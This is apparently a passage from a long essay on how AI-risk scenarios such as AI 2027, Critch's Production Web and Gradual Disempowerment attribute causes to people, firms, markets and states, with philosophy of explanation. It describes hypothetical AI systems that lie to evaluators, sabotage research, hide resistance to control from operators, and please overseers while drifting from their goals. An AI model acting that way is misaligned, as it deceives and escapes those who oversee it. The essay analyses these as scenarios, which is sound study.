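Labour's share is the easiest figure to misread. Some measures count only employees' pay and benefits, while others add an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their work, which raises the share. Citrini does not define its measure, so a reader who compared its 56% for 2024 with a later figure for employees alone might see a sharp fall when only the definition had changed. It is safer to follow the direction of one published measure over several years.

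### A dashboard with a main character

Dashboards also suit agent-centred plots, because they can show readers how powerful the main character is. In the panel the AI Futures Project placed beside the text of *AI 2027*, four of the seven "key metrics" for 2026 describe only the main character, OpenBrain: $35 billion in revenue, $200 billion in capital spending, $40 billion in computing costs and 6 gigawatts of power. The panel lists the world's AI power use as 38 gigawatts, so OpenBrain uses about 16% of it.

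Lifland and Kokotajlo give the leading company's 2026 revenue in the scenario as $55 billion, while the panel shows $35 billion. Both can be right, because the $35 billion is revenue over the whole year and the $55 billion is annualised, which means the current rate of sales projected over twelve months. A fast-growing company's annualised revenue in December is much higher than what it earned during the year.

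Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of the scenario's predictions for 2025 also shows how a summary figure depends on weighting. They averaged the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, which put progress at 58–66% of the scenario's pace. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, and the reviewers did not want that subject to dominate. Their choice is reasonable, but a reader who saw only "65%" would not know that the weighting had affected the figure.

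### Official scores and hidden dangers

The Government Office for Science uses scores in place of economic data. It rates each of its five scenarios from 1 to 5 on capability, distribution, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation, and plots the results on a six-sided chart, which makes the scenarios easy to compare. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" both score 3 for capability, but 2 and 4 respectively for labour displacement. The same level of AI can therefore lead to very different job losses, depending on whether companies use it to help workers or replace them.

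The shape of the chart can mislead, because a high score is good on some axes and bad on others. A 5 for security means AI systems behave as intended, while a 5 for displacement means they replace large numbers of workers. The published description of the "Slow Burn" chart calls that scenario weak on displacement, although its low score means most people keep their jobs. A high score for adoption mixes good and bad, since it covers both better public services and AI systems that act with less human involvement.

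The scores also describe only 2030. Even the lowest capability score, 1, means AI substantially better than today's, so officials cannot use that scale to plot progress from the present. The Government Office for Science asks readers to work out what to measure. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) wrote four scenarios for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The scenarios draw on the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, which it designed to compare AI with human abilities and plans to update regularly, so the same scale can describe AI now and in a future scenario.

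A scale that works for measuring an AI system's capability may not work for measuring its intentions. In "Take-Off", the leading AI system has learned to resist human control and hides this from its operators. Problems look isolated, repairs seem to work, and nobody can verify the system's reasoning. The scenario scores 1 for security, but only because its writers know the system's intentions. Officials in that world might well give it a 4, the same score as "Transformation Economy", where AI systems do behave as intended most of the time.

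*AI 2027* has a similar case with an actual trend. In the spring of 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to be honest, and researchers catch it lying or inventing data less often. Either Agent-3 has become more honest or it has become better at lying, and more data of the same kind would not show which. The indicators that Lifland and Kokotajlo chose to follow in the real world have the same limitation. They cover how much AI speeds up research, company revenues and valuations, the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and other benchmarks, which may show how fast AI is advancing but not what goals it has.

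Citrini avoids this problem because the AI in its memo does what its users ask. The danger there is that people lose their incomes, and governments already measure incomes, even if the figures arrive late. When the danger is a hidden goal, someone has to design a test for it. OpenBrain's safety team asks Agent-3 to assess the same plan twice, first as OpenBrain's work and then as a competitor's. If the verdict changes, the team has found a bias that counting known lies would miss, provided that Agent-3 does not recognise the test.

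## Markets, companies and states in the role of actors

Figures can show how much an economy has changed, but readers also need to know who or what changed it. Two impersonal accounts describe how people could lose control of the world, and perhaps die out, without any one person or machine causing it. Both leave readers to work out whether anybody could have prevented it.

### The Production Web

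*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, by the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), tells a story called the Production Web. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Competing technology companies use it to build management software that analyses a firm's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers soon let the software run their staff directly. Firms that make little use of it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry.

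Highly automated firms negotiate faster than others and increasingly trade among themselves. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities do business with robot manufacturers that can build almost anything, until the whole group, called the production web, can operate without outside input. Within a few years, software and robots replace the human workers at most of these companies, and the workers leave with very generous retirement packages.

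The web sells people many goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to oppose. Competition law relies on the consumer welfare standard, which judges companies by whether they harm consumers, for example through high prices. The companies have done nothing wrong by that standard. Ordinary banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the records they need for a useful audit. Even the companies' board members cannot tell whether the machines are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the factories for basic needs and the factories are well defended. Production then gradually uses up or destroys farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can live.

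Critch retells the story with different actors, and people die out in every version. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, some banks automate and keep up with the web, and regulators demand regular reports on how the companies' spending will benefit society. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. In the fastest version, independent software agents that earn commissions in a new digital currency reach deals with almost every major company within 150 days. They win over the public partly by building free houses, reaching 100,000 a day by the end of the first year.

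### Robust agent-agnostic processes

The versions end alike because of what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to play out the same way whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because, if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the people at the front choose the path, and anyone can be at the front. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one member to leave the group.

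Competitive pressure to produce drives events in the Production Web. Critch describes it as a control loop, a mechanism that brings a system back on course after a disturbance, as a thermostat does with room temperature. If one firm stops automating, its customers move to firms that continue, and the economy automates almost as quickly as before.

Critch's Flash War story applies the idea to armies. Two countries build AI systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other in response. In one version the systems retaliate automatically, and in the other human officers watch the screens under public instructions to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions. Putting people in the loop changes who launches the weapons, but each country still deters threats by making threats of its own.

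Some of these processes protect people. Critch approves of a proposal for companies to compete to find good ways to regulate AI, because such a market could keep pace with the technology even if individual regulators failed.

### Replacing one actor at a time

Critch's definition suggests a test for any scenario. The reader picks an actor at an important step, imagines a replacement who decides differently, and works out what everyone else would do next. If no replacement changes the outcome, "competition" is a fair subject for the sentence; otherwise, the reader needs to know who the actor was.

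| Story | Replacement | What follows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production Web | One software company refuses to sell management tools | Its competitors sell them | Same |
| Production Web | One firm keeps its human managers | It loses business to automated firms | Same |
| Production Web | Banks keep pace with the web | They do so by automating | Same |
| Production Web | One government makes strict rules | Production moves to countries with looser rules | Same |
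| *AI 2027* | OpenBrain stops its research | A rival reaches the same point some months later | Unclear |
| *AI 2027* | Two committee members change their votes | The committee decides the other way, by 6–4 | Different |
| *AI 2027* | Agent-4 shares its developers' goals | It has no reason to sabotage their research | Different |

The plot of *AI 2027* depends on particular people and machines, but the race behind the committee's vote is robust. If OpenBrain closed, another company's committee would soon face a similar choice. Critch lists such races among his examples, because a company that keeps its safety standards falls behind. Better committee members could solve the problem only if every leading company had them, which a reader who remembers only the vote might miss.

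The answers for the Production Web depend on Critch's assumption that somebody always fills the gap left by a refusal. One reader who admired the post pointed out that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automated ones. A single refusal matters more when there is more of this friction.

Replacing actors one at a time can also hide what a few of them could do together. If the web could survive in any one of five large economies, no single government could stop it, but all five together could. Carl Shulman, another researcher, made a similar point in the comments under Critch's post. A handful of governments control much of the world economy and even more of the AI and computing industries, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction. Shulman thought they were few enough to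 strike a bargain if their AI advisers told them honestly what was coming. So even if no single actor caused the disaster, a small group of actors may still have been able to prevent it.

### Christiano's question

Paul Christiano, who had written his own account of a gradual loss of control two years earlier, asked in the same comments at what step a company whose AI serves its shareholders would act against them. He agreed that competition makes companies produce and invest as much as they can, but argued that it does not determine what they do with the proceeds. A company could automate fully, compete at full efficiency and still pay its profits to shareholders when they asked. If food and oxygen were running out, an AI that served people would work as hard to secure them as other machines worked to secure electricity. An honest automated chief executive would also tell the board what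 was happening. Christiano concluded that the machines in the story must be misaligned, and that Critch had left out the main cause.

Critch answered with a more detailed story about the board. At first the directors meet regularly with the automated chief executive and correct its course. They then notice that these meetings slow the company down, so they tell the AI to meet with them less often. Even if it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less closely, they tell it to go ahead. Every board would like the others to stop doing this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which competition law makes harder. The AI follows its instructions throughout, but the company moves further from what anyone wanted.

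Christiano replied that an AI which keeps people happy with each decision while moving further from what they really want is a standard example of misalignment. He and Critch disagreed partly about what "alignment" means. Critch treats it as a matter of degree and warned against rounding a number close to 1 up to 1. If each decision preserved 99.99% of what the owners wanted and the losses multiplied, 10,000 decisions would preserve 37% of it and a million would preserve almost nothing. This assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way, but an AI that wanted to serve its owners would presumably look for them.

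The two also disagreed about how much it costs to care about people. Christiano gave the example of an owner who saves 95% of their income in an economy where the average is 99%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the owner's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows at a rate proportional to the fraction saved, the owner's wealth grows by a factor of 10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99), or about 6,900, and their share falls by only 31%. On these figures, competition would take a very long time to remove owners who spent a little on keeping humans alive.

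Critch accepted that the long-run cost is tiny but worried about the early years. In his example, a business culture focused only on growth emerges in one country and makes it slightly more productive. The advantage is too small to alarm any government, so rival countries copy the culture to keep up, and people with other values gradually lose influence. He expected growth-minded businesses in different countries to cooperate well because their goal is so simple. Christiano doubted this, and the two did not resolve their disagreement. He argued that an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money, and that the market would favour companies that kept their methods secret or sold them.

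Another commenter suggested that the dispute depends on how hard it is for the board to check the AI by meeting with it. If a small team could check the system in a couple of days, a company that skipped the check would have made a bad choice under pressure, and a rule requiring checks might be enough. If checking took a large part of the effort of training the system, researchers would first have to make it easier. Companies could measure and publish how long a reliable check takes and how much it costs.

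Christiano had also drafted a story, and Critch's post reminded him to publish it. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), he calls the two stories similar in many ways, but he titled his an alignment failure. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought both stories required failures of both alignment and coordination, and Critch agreed with him that they would not be very plausible if people largely fixed either problem.

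The replacement test can miss a defect that all the actors share. Every company in the Production Web runs on AI whose true objectives are, in Critch's description, "large and opaque networks of parameters". Replacing one company with another leaves that defect in place, so the test identifies only competition. A reader also has to ask what all the actors share and what would happen if it changed for all of them at once.

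### From the economy to culture and the state

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if each AI system did what its users asked. In their account, institutions serve people today both because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people's work and so have to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than it appears to, since nobody has seen a society without it.

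Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and payments for labour about 60%. Companies grow, ship and serve coffee because customers have money, and most customers have money because they work. If AI did the work, the people whose wishes now guide production would no longer earn wages. Companies would adopt AI because it is easy to copy, works without rest and is exempt from many of the taxes and rules that apply to employees. Workers would have less reason to train for jobs they expected to lose, which would make companies need AI even more.

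Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of harm. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than today while controlling a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. In one of their diagrams, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages could mislead officials, as share prices do in Citrini's memo.

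Cultural ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. This limit on the damage weakens once AI systems also write, recommend and consume much of what circulates. A small early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting can now bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

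States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to a rentier state, which gets its income from a resource such as oil and so has less need to listen to its citizens. This is only a tendency, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police willing to obey, and automated forces would remove their chance to refuse. Elections could continue while AI systems drafted laws, advised politicians and carried out policies.

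One might expect these institutions to keep each other in check. Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one to repair another can instead move the weakness to a new place. For example, suppose that automation reduces wages and a government responds by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income:

1. The payments keep people fed, but the government now gets its money from companies and no longer from workers.
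2. Citizens have lost a source of pressure on the government, and the government has gained one over them, because it can reduce the payments.
3. Voters demand more direct control over the state. Policy then follows public opinion more closely, so whoever shapes opinion gains power.
4. AI companies can shape it through the media they own, and can lobby politicians with their profits.
5. If the government regulates the media to protect voters, officials gain power over what voters hear.

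Each step is possible, but Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how likely or how strong any of them is. A constitutional right to the payments, for instance, might weaken the second step.

The argument only partly answers Christiano. Representatives that served their owners perfectly might still fail to reach an agreement that all the owners wanted, as honest diplomats sometimes fail to prevent an arms race. One of the co-authors, replying to readers, was not certain of this and thought it depended mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve when everyone becomes smarter together.

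*Gradual Disempowerment* makes the harm clear but not how long people have to prevent it, and lists the thresholds beyond which they could not recover among its open research questions. Estimates of likelihood come from individuals and vary widely. In 2021 Critch put the chance of extinction this century through two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology at 10% or more, and through a takeover by a single power at about 3% at most. Kulveit and colleagues quote his 2024 estimate of a 50% chance of extinction through a gradual loss of control. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that he saw a 70–80% chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100, though he expected a faster takeover to interrupt the gradual process.

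### What if people fight back?

In an August 2026 paper, Jedlička says he thinks gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. Displaced workers have often organised. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. The direct effect of such protests was often short-lived, but Jedlička argues that the people AI displaces may be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly to win protection from AI. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and radicals who have lost work or independence to it.

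He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's labour protections and welfare systems might soften the loss of jobs, while the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies use AI and what the public hears about it. A scenario in which every country reaches the same outcome needs to include a reason why such differences stop mattering.

Jedlička calls his alternative a "social singularity", in which people expect advanced AI to arrive soon and respond strongly enough to redirect its development before it does. Forecasting disempowerment could then help prevent it. He does not offer a method for building scenarios, and he accepts that events might follow the gradual path for years before unrest interrupted them. A failed revolt could even strengthen the existing order.

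Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance, so it is too strong to say that their whole paper includes only reinforcing feedback. They propose mandatory human oversight, taxes on AI revenue and cultural norms that favour human control. But they expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it, and countries that hold back may lose ground to countries whose people have less power. They also expect AI surveillance to let governments stop unrest before it becomes effective. Jedlička's criticism applies better to their forecast, which doesn't include anyone fighting back with partial success.

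A year before Jedlička's paper, Duvenaud made a bolder argument about protest. He told Wiblin that states can tolerate civil disobedience today because most people have jobs to go to. He thought that if 30% or 40% of the population had unlimited time for activism, a state that let activism remain as effective as it is today would collapse. Governments would therefore restrict political freedom, so resistance would speed up people's loss of influence. He also expected politicians to promise to protect jobs, but thought competition would leave them no workable way to do it.

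Whether protest restrains the process or accelerates it may depend on which comes first, mass unemployment or automated policing. If unemployment comes first, a government that wants to suppress protest will still need human police, some of whom will have relatives among the protesters. Protesters lose that protection if automated policing comes first. Neither Duvenaud nor Jedlička says which order to expect, but a scenario could easily include it, and readers could track both trends.

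The effect of differences between countries depends on how much a country loses by being cautious. Christiano's savings example suggests that a country could give up a little growth for a long time and keep most of its relative wealth. A small military disadvantage might be much more dangerous. A scenario that treats "competition" as one force leaves out this difference between losing market share and losing a war. Kulveit and colleagues cite Allan Dafoe's argument that economic and military competition can constrain the overall outcome even when everyone is free to act uncompetitively for a while.

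### Who decided?

A sentence such as "the market demanded automation" may describe a real constraint or hide a decision. Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods a year and its costs are $95 million. Its rivals automate and cut their prices by 10%. If the company matches their prices without automating and sells the same quantity, its revenue falls to $90 million and it loses $5 million a year, so its board has little choice. A company with costs of $65 million would still make a profit of $25 million, down from $35 million. Its board could refuse to automate, so if it automated anyway, "the market demanded" would hide the fact that it preferred the extra $10 million.

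The claim that competition leaves no choice can be true of a company but misleading about a government. No board in the low-margin industry could afford to slow automation alone, but a minister might be able to slow it for every company at once. The minister may also face competition from other countries, in which case the next question is who could negotiate a treaty.

Verbs often decide which of these a reader sees. In the version of the Production Web in which the banks adapt, some people ask officials to shut the companies down, but "governments find no way to achieve this goal without engaging in civil war". So there was a way, and the governments judged it too costly. They may well have been right, but "find no way" makes a refusal sound like an impossibility. In the same version, Critch writes that "countries with stricter regulations end up loosening their regulatory stance". The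 phrase "end up" passes over the moment when somebody chose to loosen the rules. The following lines are an illustration of how that moment might read with the deciders named:

> In March the finance minister learned that two automated manufacturers would move abroad unless the government stopped requiring them to explain how their spending benefited society. The head of the regulator wanted to keep the requirement. The minister expected the move to reduce national output by 3% and probably lose the government the next election, and the cabinet voted nine to six to drop the requirement.

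Readers of this version can ask whether 3% was a sound estimate, and whether neighbouring countries would have agreed to keep the same requirement. The decision would have changed if two people had voted differently. The rewrite also adds details that Critch did not supply and that could easily be wrong. If any cabinet would have voted the same way, his shorter sentence states the more general truth, and readers of the longer version would blame the named minister for something a successor would also have done.

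"Markets" is a reasonable subject when there is no single decision to name, as when Kulveit and colleagues warn that "markets might stop producing resource-intensive human goods". In their account, thousands of companies sell to whichever customers pay most, and those customers are increasingly machines, but nobody plans to starve people. A fuller account would add that governments could reserve farmland for food.

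They also warn that "human decision-making might come to be seen as an inefficiency or security risk", without saying who would see it that way, and here the omission matters more. Voters could still replace ministers who came to believe it, but a new minister might change very little if the AI systems that ran the ministries believed it.

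## Whether an economy or an institution can be a cause

Historians argued about impersonal accounts of events long before anyone wrote them about AI. In *The Mediterranean and the Mediterranean World in the Age of Philip II*, the French historian Fernand Braudel (1972) put geography and economies before kings and battles. The first part of the book is about mountains, plains, islands and climate, and the second is about trade, prices, empires and societies. Only the third covers "events, politics and people". The Battle of Lepanto, fought at sea between Christian and Ottoman fleets in 1571, appears more than a thousand pages into the English translation. Braudel wrote much of the book from memory as a prisoner of war in Germany. In Time's *The Master of the Mediterranean*, he recalled that he had to believe history "was written at a much more profound level" than daily events.

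The philosopher Paul Ricoeur replied in *Time and Narrative, Volume 1* that the book still has a plot. He used "plot" to mean whatever joins separate events into one intelligible story, an idea he took from Aristotle's account of tragedy and extended to history. According to the essay *La narración histórica en la teoría de Paul Ricoeur*, he held that Braudel's structures and trends hide a plot in which the Mediterranean becomes a "quasi-character", a collective that fills a character's role. The plot is the region's loss of its place at the centre of world history as power and trade move to the Atlantic and northern Europe.

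Braudel's headings support Ricoeur. They include "Distance, the First Enemy" and "The Mediterranean invaded by Spanish coins", and the chapter on the years after 1580 is called "Out of the Limelight". Yet even this book ends its narrative with a king, as the last heading before the conclusion is the death of Philip II in September 1598.

Taking people out of a history therefore need not remove the plot, and may only make it harder to see. Readers are more likely to ask why a writer chose a particular hero than why the writer chose "labour" or "the economy". The choice matters because writers can tell many stories from the same material, as Wood points out in *On Paul Ricoeur*. Suppose that over ten years wages fall from 56% to 40% of national income while the prices of most goods halve. One writer could call this the decline of labour and another the end of scarcity. Both could report every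 figure correctly, and their quasi-characters, workers in the first story and consumers in the second, would be mostly the same people.

Wood also describes Ricoeur's own concession that narrative emphasizes the order of events at the expense of the will and the moment of decision. This applies to stories about people too, since a choice can look inevitable once it is part of a sequence.

A quasi-character only has to hold a story together, and it could do that without causing anything.

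### The flask and the molecule

*In Defense of Explanatory Ecumenism* (Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit, 1992) argues, against the social theorist Jon Elster, that more detail does not always improve an explanation. In the two philosophers' best-known example, someone boils water in a sealed glass flask until the flask cracks. One molecule hit the glass at a weak point and broke it, so a complete history of the crack would include that molecule. But the temperature explains something that the molecule's path does not. In water that hot, some molecule was almost certain to hit the glass hard enough, and if that one had missed, another would soon have done the same damage.

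Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation, by analogy with a computer program, which ensures that a result appears on the screen although the circuits do all the physical work. Likewise, the temperature ensures that the flask cracks, although only the molecules push on the glass. Knowing where the molecule struck helps a glassmaker find the weak point, and knowing the role of temperature helps anyone who wants to save the flask by turning down the heat. In Critch's Production Web, competition plays the same role as temperature, since replacing one firm with another would not change the outcome.

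Pettit's later chapter, *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, distinguishes programming for an effect from making a difference to it. A property programs for an effect if any way of realising the property would bring about the effect. It makes a difference if its absence would also ensure that the effect did not occur. Competition might program for automation without making a difference to it. Firms in a competitive industry automate to survive, but a monopoly might automate just as quickly to increase its profits. Someone who read that "competition drove automation" could wrongly conclude that a merger would slow it.

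Bliss and Fernandez, in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that the account covers only some scientific explanations, because it works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. As the distinction is usually drawn, temperature is a higher-level property because it belongs to a whole made of molecules. Being a sedative is a higher-order property because it means having some chemical property or other that makes people sleepy.

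If "competitive pressure" means that rivals can undercut a firm's prices by 10%, an economist could measure it before any firm automates. But if it means whatever made the firms automate, then saying that competitive pressure made them automate is true by definition and doesn't explain why they did.

### From one social fact to another

A program explanation depends on the claim that somebody else would have acted in much the same way, and readers can check this only if they know what the people or firms involved were likely to do. In *Foundations of Social Theory* (1990), the American sociologist James Coleman used a diagram to show how individuals connect a social condition, at the top left, to a social result, at the top right. Impersonal accounts usually link the first directly to the second. Coleman adds a longer route through the individuals below. The condition changes their situation,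 their situation changes how they act, and their actions combine to produce the result. Raub (2023), in *Coleman's Diagram*, labels these three links "bridge assumptions", "theory of action" and "transformation rules". The individuals can also be organisations, such as companies or states.

Coleman's main example is Max Weber's argument that Protestantism encouraged capitalism. Weber explained how religious doctrine gave believers values such as a duty to work hard at one's calling, and how those values changed their economic behaviour. But he said almost nothing about how the behaviour of many separate people produced a new kind of economy. Capitalism needs both employers and workers, and Coleman complains that Weber never seriously considers whose behaviour mattered. Coleman finds the same gap in theories that explain revolutions by frustration, because a revolution takes organisation as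 well as many angry people.

In *Understanding the Coleman boat*, Ylikoski (2021) treats each link as a question and adds a feedback arrow, because what some people do changes the situation of others. One of his examples is Espeland and Sauder's study of the law school rankings in the magazine *US News*. The table compares this example with an invented sentence typical of impersonal scenarios, "AI advice weakened parliament".

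| Question | Law school rankings | "AI advice weakened parliament" |
|---|---|---|
| How does the change affect people? | Applicants can compare schools without expert knowledge | Perhaps ministers can get a draft law overnight |
| What do they do differently? | They choose schools by rank | Perhaps they stop consulting members of parliament |
| How do others respond? | Employers start to use the rankings and deans worry about them, so rank matters even more | Unknown |
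| How do these actions produce the result? | Schools change their admissions, spending and teaching, and become more alike | Unknown |

Readers can often guess the first two answers. The missing answers matter more, because members of parliament might refuse to pass laws they had no part in writing, and ministers would then have to consult them again. The loop in Citrini's memo is more complete because it describes how both households and companies respond.

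Averages are a poor guide to how individual decisions combine into an overall outcome. Ylikoski cites the sociologist Mark Granovetter's threshold model, which is usually applied to riots but works equally well for firms. Suppose that each of 100 firms automates once a certain number of others have done so, and that their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The first firm automates regardless, which triggers the second, then the third, until all 100 have automated. If the second firm's threshold were 2 instead of 1, only the first firm would automate, even though the average threshold would barely change.

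The average threshold is about 49.5 in both industries, so a writer who knew only the average could not predict which one would automate. Replacing the managers of a single firm would change the whole outcome, and "competition" would explain it poorly. The result would be as robust as the crack in the flask only if several firms were ready to automate at every stage.

Little (2012) argues in *Explanatory Autonomy and Coleman's Boat* that not every explanation has to go through individuals, since other sciences explain things at their own level without referring to the smallest parts. In his blog post *Microfoundations and meso causation* (2012), he accepts that every institution rests on what people do, but treats this as a fact about what exists, not a rule for explaining it. Ylikoski likewise rejects the reading of Coleman's diagram on which large-scale social facts have no causal power.

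Coleman accepts an explanation if it tells people enough to change the system in the way they intend. He also allows that simple indicators sometimes predict better than a model of the parts. For example, recent weather nearby may be a better guide to the current weather than a model of air masses. But indicators quickly become less useful as they get further from the event, which is a reason to include the individual steps in a scenario that covers decades.

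### Changing a total

Philosophers and statisticians have a more exact test of causation, under which X causes Y if changing X, without interfering with anything else that affects Y, would change Y. The number of job adverts often falls before a recession, which helps forecasters predict one. But if a government paid firms to advertise jobs that did not exist, the number of adverts would rise and employment would not. Interest rates pass the test, because when a central bank raises them, firms borrow less.

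An economy can therefore contain causes that are not people. Ross's *What is social structural explanation?* gives a causal account of explanations that appeal to public policies, economic systems and social hierarchies. However, the test does not show how general a cause should be. Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem* (2016) argues that the test either gives no reason to prefer "interest rates rose" to a list of individual loans, or favours descriptions so abstract they are almost empty. "Conditions became bad for employment" would pass the test perfectly as a cause of job losses, but an official could not act on it.

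Totals create a further difficulty. The test assumes that only the new value of X matters, and not how someone brought it about. Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), show how this can fail, using total cholesterol. In their simplified example, one type of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease and the other, HDL, prevents it. They invented these probabilities:

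| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Chance of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% |
| High | High | High | 30% |

If a doctor changes a patient's total cholesterol to "medium", the effect on risk depends on which kind of cholesterol ends up high. The risk becomes 10% if it is HDL and 80% if it is LDL.

Ordinary statistics would not reveal this. In the example, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL. So 12% of the population has a medium total with high HDL and 32% has a medium total with high LDL, which means about 61% of people with a medium total have heart disease. That figure is correct for the group but would be the wrong forecast for any patient a doctor moved into it. A randomised trial might not reveal the problem either. If every patient took a drug that raised HDL, the trial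 would give one clear result, but doctors could not tell from it that a different drug with the same effect on the total could do harm.

Spirtes and Scheines then change the numbers so that the risk of heart disease depends only on total cholesterol: 10% when it is low, 30% when it is medium and 80% when it is high. Total cholesterol then has a definite effect on heart disease. It still has no definite effect on another disease in the example, which depends on HDL alone. Whether a total is a good explanatory variable can therefore depend on the outcome being explained.

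Temperature is a good variable for explaining the crack because nearly all of the countless ways the molecules in boiling water can move lead to a broken flask. Pettit's definition also requires that any way of realising the property bring about the effect. Total cholesterol in the first example fails that requirement.

"AI's share of economic activity" often fails it too. Suppose that people do 80 units of work and AI does 20. AI's share could rise from 20% to 30% in at least three ways:

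| What happens | Human work | AI work | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over 10 units of human work | 70 | 30 | 30% |
| AI does new work and people carry on as before | 80 | 34.3 | 30% |
| Human work collapses and AI work stays level | 46.7 | 20 | 30% |

Human work falls by an eighth in the first case, does not fall in the second and falls by more than 40% in the third. The claim that the rise in AI's share put people out of work might be true in the first case but would be false in the second. In the third, it would reverse cause and effect, because the loss of human work raised the share.

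Where AI does the work also matters. Ten percentage points of AI's share would have a very different effect on citizens' ability to resist a government if they were in policing rather than advertising. A state that promised to hold AI's share at 30% could keep its promise by banning AI from hotels while automating the army.

The share could still be useful for some purposes, such as planning power grids, even though it would mislead a minister for employment. If total work stayed the same and every kind of AI work used a similar amount of electricity, a ten-point rise would have roughly the same effect on electricity demand wherever it happened.

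Spirtes and Scheines consider several honest answers to a question about an ambiguous total. A researcher can give the whole range of possible effects, estimate how likely each mix is, or say "can't tell". A scenario writer can also choose the mix and tell readers what it is. For example, "AI's share of police work rose from 20% to 30% as forces stopped replacing officers who retired" gives readers a much better idea of what might follow than the percentages alone.

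### Which groups can decide

A cause need not make decisions. The temperature of water can break a flask, and a rise in interest rates can put people out of work. But saying that an economy or institution "decided", "wanted" or "refused" implies that it is an agent. *Group Agency* (2011), by Christian List and Philip Pettit, sets out what a group needs to be an agent. It must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act when the two differ. Its judgements must also be reasonably consistent.

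Consistency is harder for a group than it sounds. Suppose three officials who run a ministry agree that they should ban an AI system only if it is dangerous and a ban would work.

| | Is it dangerous? | Would a ban work? | Should we ban it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Official B | Yes | No | No |
| Official C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each official is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. To act as an agent, the ministry needs a procedure that prevents this, such as having the officials vote only on the first two questions and letting the third answer follow from them. The ministry would then ban the system even though two of the three officials opposed a ban, so it would be accurate to say that the ministry banned the system but not that its officials wanted to.

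A company usually meets List and Pettit's conditions. Its accounts and reports represent its position, it has targets, and its managers act when results fall short. A ministry can meet them too, but less clearly if its departments pursue conflicting aims or if it only carries out the cabinet's orders. Coleman discusses a similar problem with Diplomacy, a board game in which each player represents a European power in 1914. Critics object that a single player cannot represent a nation's internal conflicts, such as those that lead a ruler to provoke a foreign war to unite people at home. More complex diplomatic games therefore sometimes give one nation several players.

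A market does not meet the conditions. Coleman gives it as an example of a system that has well-defined properties, such as prices, but is not an actor. Buyers and sellers each look for the best deal, which pushes their many rates of exchange towards a single price. The price of wheat carries information about the harvest, so it looks a little like a representation. Traders even remove some inconsistencies by buying wheat where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. But the market has no goal of its own to act on if bread became too expensive for people to buy.

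Whether a cause is an agent matters to readers who want to know who could prevent a harm. Citizens can warn a ministry or sue a company, and either might then change its plans. Nobody can give a market a reason to stop, although a government can change the conditions under which people trade. An industry is not an agent either, unless its firms set up a body that can decide for them, such as a cartel.

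List and Pettit's conditions for agency don't obviously require a human to keep the accounts or choose the targets. If software did both, a company could remain an agent after its last employee left, and "the company decided to expand" could be true even though no person had decided anything.

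## Experiments on wording that names or omits a doer

Even when "The company decided to expand" is true, readers may infer more from it than the facts support. Psychologists have studied this with pairs of texts that describe the same event in different grammar. Agentive wording makes someone or something the doer, as in "she toppled the candle". Non-agentive wording reports the same change without a doer, as in "the candle toppled". Unlike the passive ("the candle was toppled"), it doesn't imply that somebody did it.

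### The restaurant fire

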